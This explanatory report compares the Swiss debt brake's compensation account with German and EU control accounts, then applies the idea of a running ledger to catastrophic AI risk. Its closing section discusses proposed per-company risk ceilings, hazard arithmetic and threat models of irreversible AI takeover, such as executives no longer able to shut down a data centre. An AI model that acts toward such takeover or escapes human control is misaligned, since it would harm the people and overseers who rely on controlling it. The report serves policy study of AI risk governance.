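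Economists can't observe how Switzerland would have fared without the debt brake, so they have to estimate it. The synthetic control method uses a weighted average of other countries, with the weights chosen so that the average matches Switzerland as closely as possible before the rule. After the rule, the same average estimates what Switzerland would have done without it, and the gap between that average and Switzerland's actual record is the estimated effect.

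Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, applied this method to the federal debt ratio, using a comparison group of OECD countries and data from 1980 to 2010. They estimate that the rule reduced the ratio by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year, or 19.7 points in total by 2010. They also checked whether the Confederation had shifted debt to the cantons and municipalities or cut investment, and found no evidence of either.

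Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, focused on the budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle. They compared Switzerland with a weighted average drawn from 23 possible comparison countries: 29 per cent Ireland, 24 per cent Slovakia, 18 per cent the Netherlands, 15 per cent Israel and small shares of the others. The balance of this composite closely tracked Switzerland's from 1995 to 2001. From 2003 to 2007, Switzerland's balance was better by an average of about 3.6 per cent of GDP.

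To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they pretended that each of the other countries had introduced a debt brake in the same year. Switzerland's gap, relative to how well the method had fitted the earlier years, was the largest of the 24. A country picked at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of coming first. Switzerland stayed first when they removed countries with small weights, but with only 15 countries left, the chance rose to about 7 per cent.

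Other checks were less reassuring. During the period, 16 of the 23 comparison countries adopted a fiscal rule, changed one, or came under the European Union's. Pfeil and Feld argue that this makes their estimate too low, since those rules should have improved the other countries' finances as well. When they removed Israel, the estimated effect rose to 5.8 points. Without Slovakia, the synthetic country no longer matched Switzerland well even before 2003.

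The adjustment for the economic cycle is a more serious problem. Federal receipts are about a tenth of Swiss GDP, so when output is 1 per cent below trend, the Confederation loses about 0.1 per cent of GDP in receipts. Pfeil and Feld subtract the whole output gap from the balance, which treats the loss as 1 per cent of GDP. Their measure therefore shows a Swiss structural deficit of 2.4 per cent of GDP in 2000, a year in which federal finances did well. Ireland and Slovakia make up half of the synthetic country and grew very fast before 2008. Their booms would make the synthetic country's adjusted balance look much worse than it was, which could account for a good part of the 3.6 points.

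The two studies also disagree about whether this method can measure the rule's effect on debt. Pfeil and Feld tried and got no clear answer. Actual Swiss debt was above that of the synthetic country from 2003 to 2005 and fell below it later. But from 2008, the financial crisis pushed up debt in the comparison countries, notably France. The 19.7-point gap in Salvi and colleagues' study covers the same crisis years, so some of it may reflect the crisis abroad rather than the Swiss rule.

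The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. In 2010, 19.7 per cent of GDP was about 113 billion francs. If the estimate is right, the Confederation would have borrowed an extra 14 billion a year for eight years without the rule, equal to about a quarter of its ordinary spending. That is about twice the yearly increase in debt during the 1990s, and most of the eight years were prosperous.

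Wider surveys suggest smaller effects. Brändle and Elsener (2024), in *Do fiscal rules matter?*, review research from many countries. Both work for the Federal Finance Administration, which runs the debt brake, but they openly discuss the weaknesses of studies that favour such rules. Governments that already care about low debt are more likely to adopt a rule, and they may wait until recovery is under way. The review covers a 2018 analysis of 30 studies by Heinemann and colleagues, which found that rules reduce deficits by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of GDP. It also found that the effect shrinks when researchers allow for these problems, and that journals tend to publish the more favourable results.

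| Study | Evidence | Estimated effect of a fiscal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Switzerland and OECD countries, 1980–2010 | Federal debt 19.7 points of GDP lower by 2010 |
| Pfeil and Feld | Switzerland and 23 countries, 1995–2007 | Adjusted balance 3.6 points better; effect on debt unclear |
| Asatryan and colleagues | Switzerland in a set of historical case studies | Debt about 30 points lower |
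| Heinemann and colleagues | 30 studies published 2004–2014 | Deficit 1.2 to 1.5 points lower, before allowing for bias |
| Caselli and Reynaud | 142 countries, 1985–2015 | Balance 0.6 points better if a weak rule becomes a well-designed one |

The lower rows mostly concern other countries, and the Swiss rule may be better than average. But the rough estimate from spending growth, a little under 1 per cent of GDP by 2012, is close to these lower figures. The rule probably kept tens of billions of francs off the federal debt in its first decade, but probably not more than 100 billion.

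Michele Salvi, the lead author of the 2020 study, also wrote a fact sheet for the liberal think tank Avenir Suisse, *The debt brake* (2024). It assumes that federal debt would be 400 billion francs without the rule and calculates that the Confederation would then pay over 4 billion more in interest every year. This extends the comparison well beyond 2010, although Pfeil and Feld warn that the method captures short-run effects and that unrelated shocks affect the results over longer periods. The interest figure also assumes a rate of 1.5 per cent, whereas ten-year federal bonds yielded an average of 0.3 per cent in 2025.

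### Voters who already wanted thrift

The debt brake won the approval of 84.7 per cent of voters, so it may reflect Swiss thrift as much as cause it. Pfeil and Feld reply that their method accounts for this, because if the Swiss had always been unusually thrifty, the budgets before 2003 would show it, and the synthetic country would have to match those budgets. They also cite research on the cantons that controlled for voters' preferences and still found that fiscal rules improved budget balances.

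This answers the objection only if preferences stayed the same. The rise in debt during the 1990s may have made voters more cautious, and they had already accepted a temporary deficit limit in 1998. A change in opinion just before the rule would look the same as an effect of the rule. The method is unlikely to separate the two with only seven years of earlier budgets.

Public support also helps the rule work. No court or outside authority like the European Union enforces it, and Beljean and Geier attribute its credibility to the large majority that approved it in 2001 and to continuing support for cautious budgets. Salvi and colleagues also argue that the popular vote helped with enforcement, and for this reason they discuss how far their findings would apply in other countries. A government that copied the formula without comparable support could not count on the same result.

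### What the studies leave out about the account

The Swiss studies all test the debt brake as a package that includes the vote, the ceiling, the new budget procedure and the compensation account, so they can't show what would have happened with a ceiling but no account. Pfeil and Feld call the account the centrepiece of the rule and cite earlier praise for how it keeps past deviations from being forgotten. That is a judgement about its design, since no one has yet had to apply its correction duty.

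Evidence on correction duties has to come from elsewhere. In the IMF working paper *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads*, Acalin, Martinez and Roch (2025) looked for countries whose rules specify in advance what the government must do after a breach. They found only six among more than 120 countries with fiscal rules, and Switzerland was not one of them. In Costa Rica, for instance, permitted spending growth falls as debt rises, and when debt exceeds 60 per cent of GDP, the rule also limits increases in pensions and public salaries.

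They again used synthetic controls and found that such rules reduced the extra interest investors demand by about 25 per cent, or 0.75 percentage points, over a year. This suggests that lenders take a specific correction duty seriously. But the study measures investors' confidence, not later savings, and covers only six countries. Costa Rica also began a series of IMF programmes in 2020, which may have reassured lenders. The Swiss duty is less specific than the duties in the study, because Article 17 requires a lower ceiling without naming the programmes to cut.

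### Restraint when Parliament sets the budget

The spending ceiling applies earlier than the compensation account, before Parliament has approved any money. Beljean and Geier write that the ceiling changed how the government prepares its budget. Offices used to submit their spending wishes first, and the finance minister then had about two months to reduce them, though six colleagues seeking support for their own plans might oppose the cuts. Now the government sets the total first and divides it among the ministries. They consider having a clear limit more important than the technical details of how it is calculated.

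The budgets suggest that the spending ceiling binds. From 2007 to 2011, planned spending was between 166 and 648 million francs below the ceiling, or at most about 1 per cent of the budget. The margins for 2025, 2026 and 2027 are smaller. Governments that wanted to spend much less than the rule allowed would not have planned so close to the ceiling every year. How much more they would have spent without the rule is unknown.

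According to Brändle and Elsener, Luechinger and Schaltegger found that fiscal rules in the cantons made both planned and actual deficits less likely between 1984 and 2005, with about twice the effect on planned deficits. Cantonal finance ministers tended to forecast pessimistically to restrain their colleagues, and strict rules reduced their need to do so. A rule's effect on planned deficits can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on actual ones.

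The debt brake ties its spending ceiling to receipts, so spending can rise when receipts rise. The Avenir Suisse fact sheet reports that federal spending per person, after inflation, is about 20 per cent higher than in 2003, because tax revenue grew faster than the economy. Avenir Suisse sees this as a reason to keep the rule strict. It also means the debt brake has limited borrowing much more clearly than it has limited the size of the state.

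The dispute over recent savings shows how quickly better forecasts can remove the pressure to save. The government proposed Relief Package 27, a set of savings to keep budgets from 2027 within the ceiling. The Council of States cut the package by a third in December 2025. Before the National Council took it up in March 2026, economiesuisse's *Standortbestimmung Bundesfinanzen* urged the council to restore some of the savings and called further cuts to the package the worst possible outcome.

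By then the argument for savings had become harder to make. In February the government announced a surplus of 0.3 billion francs for 2025, after budgeting for a deficit of 0.8 billion. The Federal Finance Administration's *5 questions and answers on the 2025 financial statements* (2026) still described federal finances as tight, and put the long-run average error in estimates of receipts at only 0.3 per cent. That average can hide large errors in single years, and whether a particular round of cuts was necessary depends on the single-year errors.

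In June 2026, after estimates of tax receipts rose by 1.8 billion francs, the government decided against further cuts. Its budget proposal for 2027 was 184 million francs below the ceiling. Under the old estimates, the same spending would have exceeded the ceiling by about 1.6 billion, if the whole increase applied to that year. If the new estimates prove too high, the credit in the compensation account will absorb the shortfall.

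The National Council rejected the 2027 budget on 3 December 2026, and Parliament had not approved one as of 5 December. The rejection does not breach the debt brake, which limits total spending but does not settle how the two chambers divide it.

### Has the rule squeezed investment?

Critics of the debt brake fear that it protects the current budget but harms the future economy. Investment is easy to cut because the law rarely fixes its level and the damage from cutting it appears only years later. The Swiss ceiling covers investment like any other spending, so the Confederation can't borrow for a new railway line under the ordinary rules, even if the line would serve the public for fifty years. Alliance Sud argues that Switzerland has enormous room to borrow to invest in its future.

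Some countries have used a "golden rule", which lets the government borrow for investment but not for running costs. Beljean and Geier see a loophole, because the definition of investment is open to dispute. For example, public accounts don't count education spending as investment, although economists have good reason to, and once it qualified, other items would follow.

Data from the first decade don't support the critics' fear that the rule would reduce investment. Beljean and Geier calculate that investment averaged 12.0 per cent of federal spending from the 1980s to 2002 and 12.2 per cent from 2003 to 2011. It also stayed at 1.2 to 1.3 per cent of GDP. The Swiss Federal Council pointed out in 2013 that special transport funds help cover peaks in investment, which eases the conflict with a yearly ceiling.

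Later figures are harder to interpret. In *Schuldenbremsen*, a presentation to the Federal Finance Administration, Feld (2023) calls the investment share stable, citing World Bank data. But the examples vary considerably, from 9.7 per cent in 2007 to 16.1 per cent in 2008, and from 6.4 per cent in 2017 to 7.9 per cent in 2018. In 2025, investment spending rose by 1.7 billion to 7.0 billion francs, or about 8 per cent of total spending, mainly because of transport and armaments. Half of the increase was the one-off payment to the federal railways. Most of these shares are below the earlier 12 per cent, but they don't prove a decline, because the sources may define investment differently and the Confederation changed its accounting system in 2023.

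International research suggests that the design of a rule affects whether governments cut public investment. Brändle and Elsener describe a study of 75 countries by Ardanaz and colleagues, in which governments with rigid rules or no rules cut public investment by about 10 per cent on average when they reduced their deficits by at least 2 per cent of GDP. This did not happen where rules had features such as an escape clause or an adjustment for the economic cycle, and the Swiss rule has both. Other studies are less reassuring. For example, a study of 28 EU countries found that moving from a fairly weak rule to a fairly strict one reduced public investment by 0.16 per cent of GDP.

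Federal figures also cover only part of Swiss public investment, because cantons and municipalities pay for much of it and for most education. Feld and colleagues found that cantons with stricter fiscal rules did not invest less when interest rates fell between 2009 and 2018, and may have invested more.

A stable investment share would still not settle the critics' main claim, which is that Switzerland should have invested more when borrowing cost almost nothing. It would show only that investment did not fall relative to other spending. Testing the critics' claim would require evidence on the returns from projects the Confederation did not build, which the studies of investment shares don't provide.

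## How have similar accounts in Germany and the European Union worked?

Germany and the European Union (EU) each keep a running tally similar to the Swiss one, called a control account. Germany's account was in credit throughout its first eight years, so the government never had to correct a deficit. German lawmakers erased a credit of roughly 5 per cent of GDP at the end of 2015. The EU account starts with 2025, and member states can already keep much of their new defence spending out of it.

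| | Switzerland | Germany | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the account measures | Ordinary federal spending against a ceiling recalculated after the year | Federal borrowing against a limit recalculated after the year | A country's net public spending against an agreed path |
| What triggers a correction | Any deficit, with a deadline for the part above 6% of federal spending | A deficit above 1% of GDP | A debit above 0.3% of GDP in one year or 0.6% in total, if debt and the budget balance also miss their targets |
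| Pace of correction | Three years for the part above 6%, "several years" for the rest | At most 0.35% of GDP a year, and only in an upswing | By a deadline that EU ministers set |
| Use of a credit | Covers later overruns only | Covers later overruns only | Counts towards the total but not the one-year test |
| Who keeps the account | The federal government | The federal government | The European Commission |

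### How Germany records and corrects an overrun

The Swiss debt brake requires a structurally balanced budget, whereas Germany's lets the federal government run a structural deficit of up to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Germany's borrowing limit rises in a slump and falls in a boom, and it excludes financial transactions such as the sale of shareholdings. After the year ends, officials recalculate the limit using actual GDP and enter the difference between this new limit and actual borrowing in the control account.

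*Einzelfragen zur Neuverschuldungsregelung nach Art. 109 Abs. 3 und 115 Abs. 2* (2020), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives an example in which the budget allows borrowing of 21.0 billion euros, but the economy does slightly better than expected and the recalculated limit is 20.2 billion. If the government borrowed 23.5 billion, the account is debited 3.3 billion, and if it borrowed 19.0 billion, the account is credited 1.2 billion. As in Switzerland, a government can cause a debit without breaking its budget, since borrowing exactly the budgeted 21.0 billion would have produced a debit of 0.8 billion.

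A small deficit in the German account has few consequences. The provision of the debt brake's implementing act that applies to any deficit, quoted in Truger's lecture slides (2019), requires the government only to work towards balance. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires a correction once the deficit exceeds 1.5 per cent of GDP, and the implementing act lowers that threshold to 1 per cent. The research service compares a deficit below that level to an overdraft that lawmakers tolerate.

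When the account's deficit exceeds 1 per cent of GDP, the next year's structural borrowing limit falls by the excess, up to a maximum of 0.35 per cent of GDP. The limit falls only in years when output is improving relative to the economy's potential. If the deficit were 3 per cent of GDP, removing the excess of 2 per cent would take six such years at the maximum rate, or about twelve years if only every second year qualified.

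Germany requires corrections only during upswings, which avoids the Swiss risk of a correction during a recession. But this rule sets no deadline, so a long period of weak growth would postpone the correction until it ended.

The German correction is also milder than the Swiss one. At most, it lowers the permitted structural deficit to zero. The government gives up borrowing that the rule would normally allow, but it doesn't have to repay its earlier excess borrowing. A Swiss correction starts from a balanced budget, so it requires a structural surplus, which reduces the debt.

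Germany's threshold is also more generous. It is 1 per cent of GDP, or about a tenth of federal spending, compared with 6 per cent of federal spending in Switzerland.

### Why Germany erased its first balance

Germany phased in its rule from 2011 to 2015. The government estimated the 2010 structural deficit at 2.21 per cent of GDP, or 53.2 billion euros, and from that starting point lowered the limit in equal steps, from 1.9 per cent in 2011 to 0.66 per cent in 2015. The actual structural deficit fell much faster, to 0.85 per cent in 2011 and 0.31 per cent in 2012. For 2015, the finance ministry reported a structural surplus of 0.1 per cent, according to *Public finances* (2016), a chapter of the monthly report of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

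Every year of the transition therefore produced a large credit. The five annual limits add up to about 6.4 per cent of GDP, and the structural deficits, net of surpluses, add up to about 1.2 per cent. By this rough calculation, which uses the planned result for 2014, the account had a credit of about 5 per cent of GDP, or some 130 billion euros, at the end of 2015.

These results do little to show that the rule restrained anyone. IMK, a German research institute close to the trade unions, attributes them mainly to strong growth in employment and incomes and to low interest rates (IMK 2016). The starting point was also high, so the limits were easy to meet.

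*Zur Bedeutung eines positiven Saldos des Kontrollkontos für die Nettoneuverschuldung des Bundes* (2015), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes a warning the Bundesbank gave in February 2012. The bank feared that credits from the transition period would cover overruns in later bad years and so permanently suspend the duty to correct them. In 2013 lawmakers responded by amending the implementing act to delete the control account's whole balance on 31 December 2015, so the normal rule began in 2016 with an empty account.

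A credit of 130 billion euros would have made the duty to correct almost meaningless. Correction starts only at a deficit of 1 per cent of GDP, so the government could have exceeded its limits by about 160 billion euros in total before it had to act. Switzerland reset its own account in 2006 for a similar reason, but only after the transition was over. Germany made its decision more than two years in advance, when nobody knew the final balance, which made it harder to suspect lawmakers of choosing a convenient moment.

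### The German account since 2016

The new account soon built up another credit, which stood at 35.6 billion euros after the 2018 accounts, the latest balance in the research service's 2020 paper. The government could run a structural deficit of about 11 billion euros a year at the time, so the credit equalled roughly three years of permitted borrowing that it had not needed.

No correction had been necessary up to that point. The government would have had to exceed its limits by about 70 billion euros in total to trigger one, which would have used up the credit and then put the account in deficit by 1 per cent of GDP. The implementing act, the *Artikel 115-Gesetz*, still contains the section on the control account, but the section that ordered the erasure has since been repealed.

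The government can't borrow against the credit. The research service argued in 2015 that, under the Basic Law, a credit can't raise either part of the borrowing limit. The structural part is fixed at 0.35 per cent of GDP, and the cyclical part depends only on the state of the economy. Borrowing what an earlier government chose not to borrow would also defeat the purpose of a yearly limit. Switzerland doesn't let its government use credits either, but its Parliament could change that by amending an ordinary law, while on the research service's reading Germany would need to amend its constitution.

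Germany did, however, save surpluses for later use outside the control account. In 2015 the federal government put its entire surplus of almost 12 billion euros into a new reserve for spending on refugees. The Bundesbank noted that the way this transfer was counted under the debt brake created room for later spending. By 2018 the reserve had grown to about 35 billion euros, which the research service contrasts with the "virtual" credit in the control account. The Swiss Federal Council had rejected a comparable reserve for economic support in 2013. The German example shows that a government can carry surpluses forward even under a rule that forbids the use of credits, if it books the surpluses as a reserve before they reach the account.

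The balance also depends on accounting decisions, as it does in Switzerland. In 2022 the German government changed how its special funds count towards the debt brake and applied the change back to 2016, so the results of closed years could be revised.

Since a larger change in March 2025, the borrowing limit has not applied to spending above 1 per cent of GDP on defence, civil protection, the intelligence services, the security of information systems and aid to countries under unlawful attack. The control account records no overrun for this spending, however much the government borrows to fund it.

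### The EU's control account

The EU account covers the spending of all levels of government in a member state. Each country agrees with the EU on a path for the growth of its net expenditure, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopts it. Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) requires the Commission to keep an account of cumulative deviations above and below this path.

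Net expenditure leaves out interest, spending financed by the EU, national contributions to EU programmes, one-off measures and the part of unemployment benefits that varies with the economy. It also takes account of tax changes, so a government that cuts taxes has less room to spend. An unexpected fall in tax receipts does not change the entry, so the EU account avoids the largest source of noise in the Swiss one. It therefore reflects a government's decisions more closely than the Swiss account does, but changes in its debt less closely.

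A separate law, Regulation 2024/1264, which amended the EU's excessive deficit procedure, sets out the consequences of a deficit in the account. The Commission must prepare a report, the first step towards opening a procedure, if a country's debits exceed 0.3 per cent of GDP in one year or 0.6 per cent in total. This applies only if the country's debt is above 60 per cent of GDP and its budget is neither close to balance nor in surplus. If the Council then opens a procedure because of the country's debt, it sets a corrective spending path, which as a rule must make up for the accumulated deviations by a fixed deadline.

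These thresholds are far tighter than the national ones. Net expenditure in Germany is a little under half of GDP, so 0.6 per cent of GDP is only slightly more than 1 per cent of net expenditure. The one-year test also makes a credit less useful than in Switzerland, where it can absorb a large overrun. An EU country with a credit from earlier years can still face a report if it overruns by more than 0.3 per cent of GDP in a single year. Countries with low debt, however, can run up debits without triggering this part of the procedure.

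### What the first German entries would look like

The Council adopted Germany's net expenditure path on 10 October 2025, more than nine months into the first year it covers. That month the Stabilitätsrat (2025), a council of federal and state ministers that monitors public budgets, expected net expenditure to grow by 4 per cent in 2025, below the planned 4.4 per cent, and by about 5¼ per cent in 2026, above the planned 4.5 per cent. The government's budget plan for the EU, *Übersicht über die deutsche Haushaltsplanung 2026 gemäß Verordnung (EU) Nr. 473/2013*, also projects growth below the path in 2025 and 2027 and above it in 2026 and 2028.

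These projections imply a credit of about 0.2 per cent of GDP for 2025 and a debit of about 0.35 per cent for 2026. The total would remain well within 0.6 per cent. The 2026 entry would slightly exceed the one-year threshold, but this is uncertain because the projections are rounded. Germany's debt is above 60 per cent of GDP and its deficit is large, so the other two conditions would not protect it.

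Later entries depend on savings the government had not yet specified. The Stabilitätsrat's independent advisory board calculated that, without these savings, net expenditure would grow by 3 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, compared with 2.3 and 1.7 per cent in the plan. On those figures, the accumulated debit would pass 0.6 per cent of GDP in 2028 and reach about 1.4 per cent in 2029.

These figures do not include any adjustment for defence spending. In 2025 the Commission invited member states to use an escape clause for defence spending from 2025 to 2028. A country that does so can exclude the increase in its defence spending since 2021, measured as a share of GDP, up to 1.5 per cent of GDP. Germany applied, and the Commission supported the application. According to the advisory board, the published figures for net expenditure still include this spending, but the Commission corrects the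 entry in the control account.

For Germany, the exemption of 1.5 per cent of GDP was about 66 billion euros in 2025, five times the debit allowed in one year. It could easily cancel the debit projected for 2026. The Stabilitätsrat expected Germany to keep to its path overall once the clause was taken into account, provided that the missing savings materialised.

It was less clear what would happen when the clause expired. The Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2025) says a country might have to bring its net expenditure back down to the level in its original plan, or might only have to return to the planned growth rate, starting from the higher level that included the extra defence spending. Returning to the original level would make the exemption temporary. If only the growth rate had to return to plan, the extra spending would continue every year without appearing as a debit, and debt would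 keep rising above the planned level. The Bundesbank favours a return to the original level, but warns that a new plan based on the higher deficits could have the same effect as returning only to the planned growth rate.

### What this means for the Swiss account

Germany never had to correct a deficit in its account between 2011 and 2018, and neither did Switzerland between 2003 and 2025. The EU account is too new to judge.

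Switzerland and Germany have each erased a credit balance at the end of a transition, which made their rules stricter. Neither has cancelled a deficit in its account, because neither has had one. Governments have instead avoided recording overruns by changing what counts as one. Switzerland raised its ceilings from 2004 to 2006, Germany excluded much of its defence spending in 2025, and the EU corrects the entries of countries that use the escape clause. An account can therefore stay in credit while debt rises quickly. The Stabilitätsrat expected German public debt to grow from 62 per cent of GDP in 2024 to about 80 per cent in 2029, even with Germany keeping to the path overall.

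Switzerland handles exceptions better in one respect, because its amortisation account keeps emergency spending on record with a deadline for repayment. Germany requires a repayment plan for emergency borrowing but sets no deadline beyond "a reasonable period". Its defence exemption carries no duty to repay.

The EU system has the advantage that an outside body, the Commission, calculates the member states' balances, whereas the Swiss and German governments calculate their own. The Commission's independence is limited, however, because the governments that the account is supposed to restrain vote in the Council, which adopts the spending paths and approves the escape clauses.

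## What would a ledger of catastrophic AI risk record?

The Swiss, German and EU accounts record money, while a ledger of catastrophic AI risk would record hazard. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Each month's entry would be the risk ceiling minus the hazard a developer created that month. Researchers have proposed figures for such a ceiling, but nobody can measure the hazard directly, so every entry would remain an estimate even after the month ended.

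### Hazard as the unit

A running tally needs a unit that adds up over time, as francs do. Probabilities don't. If a catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance of happening in each of two years, the chance over both years can't be 120 per cent. Hazards do add up. Their sum over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, which converts into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. The two numbers are almost equal at low levels, but the gap between them widens as the risk grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent, and doubling it to 2.77 raises the probability only to 94 per cent.

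Hazards also add up across developers if the dangers are separate. Three companies that each create a hazard of 0.01 a month together create 0.36 over a year, which corresponds to a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The ledger also has to define the catastrophe, and published definitions differ. Abaluck gives the example of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by a fixed date, with access to a named model as a substantial cause. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), focuses on an irreversible AI takeover, which it admits is hard to date. An early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre, leaves governments time to act but is somewhat vague. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, is clear but may come after governments have lost the power to intervene. The group would prefer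 limits at several levels of severity. A ledger would then need a separate tally for each level, because extinction would also count as every lesser catastrophe.

### The ceilings now proposed

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, then proposed four options. Three restrict what companies do: a temporary pause on improving models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research. The fourth limits the risk itself, for example by requiring each company to create less than 1 per cent existential risk per month.

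Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a specific future period. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The group considers this the best of the four options if regulators do it well. But it expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a hostile government could abuse a system that rests on subjective judgement.

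The 1 per cent comes from a rough calculation. The group supposes that AI would need 18 months at full speed to progress from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75 per cent chance of takeover during that time. Regulation might reduce this chance to about 40 per cent without letting China take the lead. A 40 per cent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that by 18 months and three companies gives 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1 per cent. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the monthly figure would fall to 0.0057. The group would still set the monthly limit above the average, since the early months would probably be safer than the later ones.

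Even the average is very high by the standards of other industries. The group itself cites US aviation, which limits the risk of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. An AI company with a risk of 0.01 a month would have an hourly risk about 14,000 times that limit.

In Abaluck's example, regulators would have to act immediately if the risk of an extinction event within the next year exceeded 10 per cent. That is a hazard of about 0.009 a month, whereas three companies at the AI Futures Project's limit would together create a takeover hazard of 0.03 a month. The comparison is loose because a takeover need not mean extinction. Abaluck also uses 10 per cent only as an example of a risk that is clearly too high, and leaves the choice of a threshold to later work.

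### What it would take to keep the ceiling

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents a mathematical model based on the AI Futures Project's example. In the model, a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed the ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The delay is limited because a longer one could let a foreign rival overtake.

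The model divides the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

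Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Slowing down helps only if safety research makes use of the extra time. Otherwise, if a developer takes twice as long over the same advance, the total step hazard is unchanged and the state hazard doubles. In one of Gan's simulations, a strict limit on computing power for AI research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

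Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. At full speed, the hazard starts at 0.0047 a month, passes the ceiling after 13.1 months and reaches 1.20 at the end. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would create 57 times the permitted hazard, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both commitments.

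One policy that comes fairly close to that limit is for the developer to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original path of development a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so following that path then takes an eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half. The rest is free for safety research or for customers.

| Policy | Safety productivity needed to keep the ceiling (1 = assumed level) | Chance of catastrophe | Customers' loss of service value over five years |
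|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% share for safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |

These numbers depend on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, and on Gan's own assumptions, such as an equal split between state and step hazard. Gan describes them as judgements, not estimates. Others put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by the end of the century at 25 per cent, and the median answer in surveys of AI researchers is between 5 and 10 per cent. Gan's required productivity levels stay the same under these lower figures, but only because the ceiling falls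 in proportion to the hazard. The model's results also depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured.

### From a monthly ceiling to a running tally

A monthly ceiling limits cumulative hazard only loosely. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be 1.48 and the probability of catastrophe 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policies do far better because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan mentions that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly. To keep the probability at 10 per cent, for instance, the hazard from all developers together could add up to 0.105 over the 30 months, an average of 0.0035 a month, or one fourteenth of Gan's ceiling.

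None of these three proposals carries a breach forward into later periods. The AI Futures Project does not discuss whether a company that exceeds the limit one month must make up for it the next, and Gan's ceiling applies separately at each moment. Abaluck would pause a developer's work until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period, regardless of how much risk the developer had already taken.

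Gan's formulas make it possible to calculate what a simple running tally would show at full speed:

| End of month | Cumulative hazard | Total permitted by the ceiling | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.59 | +0.43 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.74 | +0.40 |
| 17 | 0.73 | 0.84 | +0.11 |
| 18 | 1.39 | 0.89 | −0.50 |

The balance turns negative only about three weeks before the end, four months after the hazard first passed the ceiling. By the end of month 17, the probability of a catastrophe would have reached 52 per cent with the ledger still in credit. The early models are weak and use little of their allowance, so the credits from those months offset the later breaches. When hazard rises this steeply, a tally that counts credits gives a much later warning than the monthly ceiling does. Whoever writes the ledger's rules would have to decide whether to count them.

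### One total or several budgets

Unused allowances can also hide a danger within a single month. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that continually estimates the risk of an AI in use and adjusts the AI to keep that risk within a budget. The paper defines risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Unlike hazard, this measure also counts small harms.

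Banerjee and Raju set separate risk budgets for the training data, the hardware and the model itself. If the budgets are 4, 2 and 4, and the estimated risks are 7, 1 and 1, the total risk of 9 is within the overall budget of 10, even though the data component has used nearly twice its share. Because unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another, they reject the total as a sufficient test and require every component to stay within its own limit.

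One of their results limits the average overrun over time and counts only the excess, so periods under budget do not cancel periods over it. They caution that a low average does not guarantee safety at any particular moment.

A ledger covering the whole industry could keep a separate account for each company. With a single total, a careful developer's unused allowance would offset a reckless competitor's overrun. Separate accounts would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much of a shared danger to assign to each company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses both its absolute risk and its marginal risk, or the risk it adds given that other developers exist.

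Marginal risk is a poor basis for a ledger. Suppose three companies offer models equally useful for making a biological weapon. Withdrawing one model would change little, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero, and the three ledgers would add up to almost nothing. Recording the full risk in each ledger would count the same danger three times. Assessors would have to estimate the shared danger once and then divide it among the companies.

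A ledger should record the sum of the risks from different kinds of catastrophe. Abaluck suggests that a headline figure might use the highest of the separate risks, which works for an alarm. But if three separate dangers each carry a risk of 0.004 a month, the total is 0.012, and a ledger that recorded only the highest would leave out two thirds of it.

### How assessors could estimate an entry

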